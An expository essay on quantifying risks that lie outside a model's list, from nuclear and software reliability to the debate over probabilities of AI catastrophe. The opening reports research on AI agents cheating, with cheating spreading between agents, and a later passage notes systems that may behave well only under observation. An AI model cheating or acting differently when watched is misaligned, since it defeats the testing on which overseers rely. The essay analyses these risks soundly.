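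Some researchers already knew of this failure mode. Vaid cites three earlier studies of cheating that passed between agents, and he predicted the effect of acceptance from research on how people follow the behaviour of those around them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board that agents used. The strength of the board's effect is unclear, because agents would probably have found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Whether the spread of cheating counts as an unmodelled failure mode therefore depends on whose risk analysis we consider.

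Once Vaid had the idea, he could use probabilities in the ordinary way, and he calculated a range of expected results for each hypothesis before running the experiments. More data from lone agents could not have led a company to the same idea, because about 7% of lone agents will cheat whether or not cheating spreads in teams. If the company had assigned a 10% probability to "something else" going wrong when agents work together, that probability would still have been 10% after a million tests of lone agents.

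## Estimating the risk that the list leaves out

The 10% that a company sets aside for "something else" is usually a guess. Engineers, statisticians and nuclear regulators have looked for evidence to replace it. Some ask how often careful safety arguments turn out to be wrong, and others ask how often testing still reveals new types of failure.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability a reader needs is

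P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at about one in a billion. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

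Retraction rates provide some evidence about P(not-A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and colleagues that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

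Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues put the probability below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe. Their argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the annual risk that Dar and colleagues reported.

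A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not-A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, may be very small. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. Nobody would survive to observe Earth's destruction, so the planet's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

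For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, P(X | not-A) × P(not-A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for so low a figure. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis of black holes at the collider, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the calculated probability is that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physicists are wrong.

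Almost any value of P(X | not-A) raises the total, because the true risk can be lower than the reported one in a billion by at most that amount, but it can be much higher. For a report that called a catastrophe nearly certain, the same correction would lower the estimate. A second independent argument also helps, because if each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million.

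Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be small when the reported risk is already moderate, but they have well-tested physics in mind. The four-layer model of AI catastrophe gave a risk of 6.25%. If that model has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and nobody can say how high the risk would be in that case, the total could be from 5% to 25%.

### Conservative claims about software

Engineers who license safety-critical software have a similar problem. In the early 1990s, the software in the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based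 Systems* (2011) that some of the reasoning was that people who were fairly confident of one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain.

To test that reasoning, suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, and will not say anything about the other 1%. In the worst case, the software always fails if she is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

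0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.01%

This is ten times the supposedly cautious figure of one in 1,000. To justify that figure, she would have to be about 99.91% confident in her claim of one in 10,000. Claiming a figure lower than one in 10,000 would hardly help, because the result would still be 1% even if the software were perfect whenever she was right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the general formula, which has the same form as Ord's. They allow a less extreme worst case if the expert can defend one.

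Evidence from use helps much more. In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts ask the expert only for the beliefs she can defend, find the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result, and update it by Bayes' theorem. Software that always fails becomes unbelievable after a few successes, so the worst case shifts to software that fails just rarely enough to have escaped notice. For the same expert, the results are:

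| Demands handled without failure | Highest probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.045% |
| 100 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 0.0104% |

The bound falls more slowly if the expert starts with more doubt. Someone who is 80% confident of a failure probability of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 clean demands before the bound falls to one in 10,000. Walley's near-ignorant intervals also shrank with clean tests, but they depended on an arbitrary number of imaginary failures, whereas this bound depends on a level of confidence that someone has to defend.

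*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, when developers fix a fault, it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix made no difference than to restart the count. This is useful for a company that patches an AI system every time a test goes wrong.

The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the tests resemble real use, so it gives no protection against a system that behaves well only under observation. A catastrophe that can happen only once provides no clean demands, so the bound would stay at 1.01%. The company would need evidence for the 99% itself. Bishop and colleagues suggest studying how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*,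 Strigini (2025) described expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong".

### Counting failures of a new type

A company can also look for evidence in its own record of incidents. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a type that has not appeared before:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / incidents seen

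In an invented example, a company has recorded 200 incidents of 40 types, and 14 of those types have occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next incident will be of a new type is 14/200, or 7%. This is reasonable because, for 14 of the 200 incidents, someone who had seen only the other 199 would not have seen that type before.

The method needs neither a prior over unknown types nor a description of them, so it gives evidence about a catch-all that conditionalization on a fixed list cannot. But the estimate may be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution of types. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 36 percentage points for 200 incidents and 5 points for 10,000. The actual error is often much smaller, but the company should treat its 7% estimate as rough.

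*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for a developer who tests a system repeatedly and must decide when to stop. If she checks an ordinary estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low, she may stop during a lucky run. The paper's upper bound allows for this because it has a 95% chance of holding after every test at once.

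They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions in which people used AI coding agents. An AI model identified the failures, which they sorted into 538 types. They then drew sessions at random from this collection, treating it as the full set of possible sessions, so they could calculate the true chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure. This chance started at about 15% and gradually fell below 10%. On average, they had to examine 3,045 sessions before they could certify that it was below 10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning to situations that appear in the data, but too rarely for a machine-learning system to handle them reliably.

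The estimate depends on how finely people sort the failures. If the company in the invented example combined its 14 one-off types into one type called "exceeded its permissions", no type would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would fall from 7% to zero. Li and colleagues suggest a more practical definition, in which a failure counts as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it.

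A more serious difficulty is that Good-Turing assumes independent draws from a source that does not change. If the company gives its agents access to customers' bank accounts, the 200 old incidents contain no examples of failures that require such access. A new model is also a new source. Nobody could have discovered emergent misalignment by sampling the original GPT-4o, because the effect appeared only after retraining. Li and colleagues can correct for tasks that are more or less common in real use than in testing, but only if they know both frequencies, and they cannot correct for tasks that testers never try. Public records of AI incidents are even less like a random sample, because people report dramatic or novel incidents more readily than dull ones.

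The estimate also measures only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are. Suppose testers certify that fewer than 1% of sessions will contain a new type of failure. Most of that 1% may be harmless, but it could include a disaster that happens once in 100,000 sessions. If customers run ten million sessions, they should expect about 100 such disasters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

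### The nuclear record

Nuclear power lets us compare estimates of rare accidents with what happened. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each will occur per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), and add up the results. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publication, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) compare these predictions with several estimates from the accident record.

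| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Assessments of existing US plants | 4 to 100, with a mean of about 50 |
| Assessments of new designs | 0.04 to 2 |
| US record, one accident in 3,840 reactor-years | about 300 |
| World record, counted in various ways | 100 to 2,000 |

The American record does not refute the American assessments. There was one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island. At a rate of 50 accidents per million reactor-years, the chance of at least one over that period was about 17%.

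The world record is harder to reconcile with that rate. One count includes six damaged reactors in 15,400 reactor-years. At 50 per million reactor-years, the probability of six or more is about 0.015%. Three of the six were at Fukushima and had a common cause. If Fukushima counts once, there were four accidents, and the probability of four or more is only 0.8%.

Siu and colleagues object that such comparisons treat all reactors as interchangeable. The American assessments were never meant to cover Chernobyl, and plants have changed since the earlier accidents. This is a good reason not to use the world average for an individual American plant. But the same objection could excuse almost any bad prediction, since every accident happens at a particular plant with its own faults. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when the gap is large. They also note that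 analysts have overestimated some risks. Early assessments relied on experts' guesses about how often problems would begin, and later data showed that the guesses were too high.

For new designs, the accident record can hardly test the predictions. At one accident per million reactor-years, we would expect about 0.015 accidents in the world's entire operating experience. The chance that the analysis is wrong then matters more than the rate it predicts. If the analysis has a 99% chance of being right, and the true rate would otherwise match the US record of 300 per million, the expected rate is about four per million. Three-quarters of that comes from the 1% chance of error.

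The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for the risk from anything missing from the model. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates known omissions from unknown ones. A plant's owner may know, for example, that its assessment leaves out earthquakes. The owner can add them to the model, or show that even the worst credible outcome would make a negligible difference. Neither is possible for a danger nobody has identified. Drouin and colleagues give no probability for unknown omissions, and rely instead on measures such as safety margins, monitoring and correcting problems as they appear.

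Published ranges may therefore look more complete than they are. Siu and colleagues explain that these ranges usually cover uncertainty about the model's inputs, and that analysts typically do not quantify "unknown unknowns".

### Risk models and safety cases for AI

Researchers are now developing similar assessments for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building a risk model and applies them to cyberattacks that use AI. This is partly so that developers and regulators can compare the risk with a threshold, as they do in aviation. American rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A model of cyberattacks can help a developer choose defences against them, but its total excludes harms that don't involve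 a cyberattack.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) predicts that uncertainty about AI systems will persist under current methods, because developers produce them by optimising huge numbers of parameters instead of assembling parts they understand. It recommends describing scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. This can reveal an omission when someone thinks of a new scenario. However, adding up these estimates gives only the risk from the listed scenarios and does not show how much risk the list leaves out.

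Other researchers focus on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that safety teams list possible objections, called defeaters, and estimate the probability that each is correct. The teams then calculate how much refuting each defeater would raise their confidence in the main claim, and use the results to decide what to investigate first.

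In a simplified example, a team has identified three independent defeaters with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, any of which would defeat the whole argument. Its confidence in the main claim is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90%. Refuting the 5% defeater would raise this to about 95%, so the team should start there. But if it refuted all three, the calculation would give 100%, even though the team might have overlooked a fourth.

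The team could avoid this by adding an entry for defeaters that nobody has raised, which would play the same role as P(not-A) in Ord's formula. The best evidence for its value would be how often similar safety cases had failed, but AI developers have only a short record of this. Independent reviewers could also look for new defeaters. Finding none in a long search would justify more confidence than finding none in a short one, unless the reviewers all shared a mistaken assumption.

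Even a well-founded confidence level is not an estimate of risk. If a safety case justifies 95% confidence that the annual chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, but there is no further evidence about the other 5%, the expected annual chance could be as high as about 5%.

### When a bound is enough

All these methods are compatible with Precise Bayesianism. Good-Turing comes closest to justifying it, because a Bayesian with a stable source and many observations can use the estimate to set the probability of her catch-all hypothesis. For an AI catastrophe, she may find some evidence about how often safety arguments fail, but very little about what would happen if the one at hand failed. She can still choose a number for that, but the evidence supports only a bound.

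Whether a bound is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the company wants to use a system for a single job and is 99% confident that its failure probability is at most one in 10,000. With the payoffs from the earlier release decision, 10 for success and −100 for failure, using the system is again worthwhile if the failure probability is below 9.1%. In the worst case, where the remaining 1% means certain failure, the overall failure probability is about 1.01%, so the company can go ahead without knowing anything more about that 1%.

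If failure were worth −10,000, the threshold would be about 0.1%. Using the system would still be worthwhile if the probability of failure were one in 10,000, as claimed, but not in the worst case. The company would have to decide whether the system would fail more than about 9% of the time if the claim were wrong, and it has no information about that from the expert or the safety case.

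## The dispute over the probability of AI catastrophe

Most of the probabilities quoted in public arguments about AI are personal estimates, not based on a safety case or incident count. They became news in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that such a figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" inside an AI lab. The public heard it as passengers would hear a one-in-ten warning from Boeing's head of safety.

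### Published estimates

| Who made the estimate | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Human extinction | About 2036 | Over 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | A few decades | 10–20% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | Death of most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| AI experts in a 2022 tournament (median) | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
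| Superforecasters in the same tournament (median) | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI systems, 2026 | About a billion deaths | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AI systems, 2026 | About a billion deaths | 2050 | Under 5% |

Soares's figure comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, and the 30.5% comes from The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports the last two rows, which come from a project that has AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes. The project is attractive partly because people can check its forecasts of small disasters and may learn something about large ones from the results.

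The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. A 30.5% risk by 2200, at a constant yearly rate, is only about 2% per decade, so Hubinger's lower figure implies a risk for the next decade about five times as high. People also use "doom" to mean different things. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But some of the estimates do conflict. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so nobody can consistently accept both Hubinger's figure and the AI systems' figure of under 5%.

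The two groups of forecasters in Lohn's example put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference. Discussion doesn't seem to narrow such gaps. In the 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with a financial incentive, but few changed their minds. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) reports that a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement about AI to differences in worldview.

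Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose early work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, has little faith in his own number. He told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. In a CNN interview that Scribner quotes, he called such figures wild guesses.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that governments should not act on guesses of this kind. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

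1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them a justification for it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past frequencies, by a theory that others have reason to trust, or by a record of good forecasts.
3. Nobody can offer any of these for human extinction caused by AI.
4. So governments should not restrict AI development because of anyone's estimate of that risk.

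Car insurers can estimate risk from past accident frequencies. They must choose which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change an estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can learn very little from these about whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent system. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to those deaths would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but the estimate would cover only current technology.

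Scientists have a usable theory for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need, based on a comparison with the brain. That comparison is shaky, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

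Some people have predicted wars and elections well, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this skill need not carry over to AI extinction, and that ordinary scores barely penalise a person who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to see the first forecaster come out ahead with 95% confidence.

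These figures overstate the problem. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ on only 1% of them and luck on the rest affects both equally, so about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Checking only the low forecasts is quicker. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should see about three of them happen. If the true probabilities are one in a million, she will almost certainly see none, an outcome that would have only a 5% chance if her forecasts were right. This check can therefore detect exaggeration for rare events that can be counted in the hundreds, but not for extinction. The argument has to rest on the doubt that forecasting skill carries over to extinction, and that doubt seems reasonable.

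Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They also said that they favour numerical forecasts in general, and that Narayanan advises a panel that produces forecasts about AI. They object only to forecasts of existential risk from AI, and mainly to governments using them. A private person could accept their argument and still have a p(doom) and update it by conditionalization, but she couldn't claim that the number has any authority over people who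 don't share her assumptions.

Gold (2026) criticises Hubinger in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that when a scientist says "10%", listeners assume the number is based on expertise and evidence. He would like AI researchers to describe the dangers without a number. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that forecasts vary so much because "we are clueless". She nevertheless suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about probability.

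### The odds behind a decision

A Bayesian will point out that governments have to do something about AI, even if it is nothing, and that whether this is wise depends on the odds. Suppose a government could delay the most powerful systems for a year. The delay would cost 0.1% of what a catastrophe would cost, and it would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth. It is then worthwhile if

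p(doom) / 10 > 0.1%, or p(doom) > 1%

The delay is worthwhile at the AI experts' median estimate of 3%, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The government still has to decide whether to delay even if it doesn't estimate the probability.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, applies this to Narayanan and Kapoor. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both claims are forecasts, and Hickman asks them to supply the numbers. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should not also have to work well if the risk is high. The question is fair, because a policy tested only against the lowest estimates has not been shown to work if the risk is high.

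Still, a decision does not reveal a probability. Soares stopped paying into his pension about ten years ago because he expects AI to cause human extinction. Elon Musk has also suggested that people may not need retirement savings, but because he expects AI to make everyone rich. Similarly, a government that allows development to continue may think the risk is below 1%, doubt that a delay would work, or have no view at all. The 1% threshold specifies which probabilities would justify a delay, but it does not show that the government has a probability. People with credal sets can use the same reasoning to escape the Dutch book argument.

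Unreliable numbers can still be informative, as an example of Hickman's shows, though not in the way she intended. Someone puts p(doom) at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, they would raise p(doom) to one in a thousand. These three figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the starting estimate. Anyone can find the mistake and ask which figure they would give up. If they had said that doom was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make them "more concerned", nobody would have noticed the inconsistency.

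Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. As evidence of accuracy, Hickman cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. One success proves little, and the forecasters had fresh news about troops and diplomacy as well as a long history of other wars. But it does show that a probability can be useful without an agreed set of past cases behind it.

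### Unknown, therefore fine

Some people find the lack of evidence reassuring. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody had foreseen what printing or fossil fuels would lead to, that every particular future of AI is a distant possibility, and that we should go ahead with AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

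Alexander asks what we would think if an alien starship a hundred miles long approached the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. He then considers two ways to improve Cowen's argument. The first is that the risk is low because none of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity. Alexander objects that we could equally note that each time a more intelligent species of human ancestor appeared, it wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred things that could happen. That would make the risk 1% only if all hundred were equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding harmless scenarios to the list.

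Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33%, after much thought. He also says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This is much the same mistake that he found in the counting of scenarios, because the result of an even split depends on how someone divides the possibilities.

A credal set handles this better than either man does. Someone with no evidence about the starship can use a range of probabilities from 0 to 1, so she has no reason to say that things will be fine or that the probability is 50%. However, belief inertia would keep her from learning from what the ship does next.

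Part of Cowen's argument still holds. He observed that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people who keep thinking up futures tend to become more pessimistic. This is an objection to the list of possibilities, similar to Grossi's point about unknown survival stories. But Cowen gives no way to estimate how many survival stories or routes to disaster are missing from the list.

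Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy, because their main argument concerns what a government may do to people without a justification, whatever the risk turns out to be. They come closer to it when they call restrictions unnecessary, since it is hard to see how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Talking about models

Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, attributes much of the dispute to two ways of reporting probabilities. Some people report the probability that their own model of AI implies. Others first adjust for flaws in their model that they cannot identify, a source of doubt Ngo calls Knightian uncertainty. When someone in the first group says "90%", someone in the second takes this as a claim to predict the future with impossible accuracy. They then argue about whether anybody could be so sure instead of discussing the reasons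 for the estimate.

His remedy is to make claims about models where possible. A pessimist can say that she has thought about the future of AI for years and sees hardly any plausible way for humanity to survive, rather than announcing that everyone will die. Her listener can turn that into a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on how far he trusts such models, and can ask her why she sees so few ways to survive.

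The adjustment follows the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety reports. Suppose the pessimist's model gives a 90% risk, and the listener thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is badly wrong. His adjusted estimate then depends on the risk he would assign without the model.

| Risk according to the model | Risk if the model is badly wrong | Listener's probability |
|---|---|---|
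| 90% | 1% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 25% | 10.6% |

Doubt about a model does not always lower the estimated probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom). A commenter on Ngo's essay said it does so only if a person's prior includes independent reasons for reassurance. Another commenter expected AI to be harder to control because it is hard to predict.

Ngo thinks the best way to give numbers under the second habit is to say that a claim is X% true, Y% false and Z% Knightian, much like Lohn's three proposed numbers. He would estimate Z from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions the person who holds it has made. That evidence is thin for AI catastrophe, as it was for safety cases. His advice therefore improves the discussion but leaves open what probability to act on. He thinks this often does no harm, because possibilities that nobody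 can conceive of rarely affect what we should do, although a person who expected many of them would spend more on general preparedness.

### Gowers and expected lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

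This argument still depends on p(doom), although it uses only the size of the reduction, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. To lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the mathematicians must eliminate a hundredth of it if it is 10%, and more than a quarter if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the risk is below 0.1%, the reduction is impossible. The work might also raise the risk. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers and investors and so speeds up its development. If a project lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points through better safety but raised it by 0.15 points through faster development, the net increase of 0.05 points would mean about four million expected deaths.

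Gowers's other reason for taking part is easier to accept. He describes the debate as having layers, in which a newcomer's first objections have standard replies, and those have further replies. He realized that his own arguments against worrying belonged mostly to the first layer. A person in that position has a probability with little resilience. A Bayesian would advise him to find out more, as Gowers did, and that advice doesn't require an estimate of how many lives he will save.

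Expected value causes more trouble when people count everyone who might live in the future. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by one in a billion would then save ten million expected lives, more than Gowers's 0.1% reduction would save among people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny probability of God's existence decisive. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* likewise warns that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. It contrasts AI with a question physicists faced in 1942, whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could calculate that the reaction would not sustain itself, but nobody has comparable equations for AI.

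### Which objections a range can answer

The critics have at least four targets, and giving up the single number deals with only one of them fully.

| Target | Objection | Effect of replacing the number with a range |
|---|---|---|
| The number | No frequency, theory or record supports it | The ends of the range need support too |
| The claim of precision | "10%" suggests more evidence than there is | Answers the objection |
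| Expected value | A huge loss makes tiny probabilities decisive | Little or none, and maxmin can make it worse |
| The list of possibilities | It omits outcomes or asks the wrong question | None |

Gold's complaint is largely about precision. If Hubinger had said "somewhere between 0.1% and 50%", few people would have mistaken it for a measurement, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask where the 0.1% and the 50% came from. Hubinger could take both ends from other people's published estimates, but that range would show how far the forecasters disagree, and the true risk could lie outside it. A range from 0% to 100% needs no support, but it gives a government nothing to act on. The argument that rival theories of AI fit the same evidence has the same problem, because it too leaves p(doom) somewhere within wide limits.

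Suppose a credal set contains many estimates of how much a policy would reduce the risk, and the lowest is one in a billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the policy has an expected value of at least ten million lives under every function in the set, so it is worthwhile under all of them unless its downsides outweigh that. Maxmin evaluates AI development using the highest probability of catastrophe in the set, which is the opposite of what these critics want. They would instead need to limit how much a loss can count or ignore probabilities below some level, and a precise Bayesian could also make either change.

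Nielsen also objects that p(doom) hides our own choices. If there is an even chance of a treaty against the most dangerous research, and the risk is 2% with the treaty and 18% without it, then p(doom) is 10%. But a government deciding whether to sign needs the 2% and the 18%, because the 10% includes a guess about what that government will do. A reader of the commentator Richard Hanania pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be expecting strict regulation, so citing their low numbers as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. A range for p(doom) has the same defect. Giving a separate probability for each policy fixes it, whether the probabilities are precise or imprecise.

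Objections to the list of scenarios are the hardest to answer with any kind of number. In the CNA commentary *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor arranges five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and suggests that this is also roughly their order from least to most probable. The vaguest is that a superintelligence would find some method that people cannot imagine. But vagueness doesn't make a scenario improbable, and this one covers any number of methods. The professor offers the reassurance that superintelligence may be some distance away, but that applies to several of his other scenarios too.

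Harford gives an example of a forecast about the wrong thing. Planners at a large mainframe maker carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Their prediction may have been perfectly accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether the power would go into mainframes, which the company sold, or into laptops and games consoles, which it didn't. A range around the forecast would not have helped, because it would still have covered only the amount of computing power and not the type of machine.
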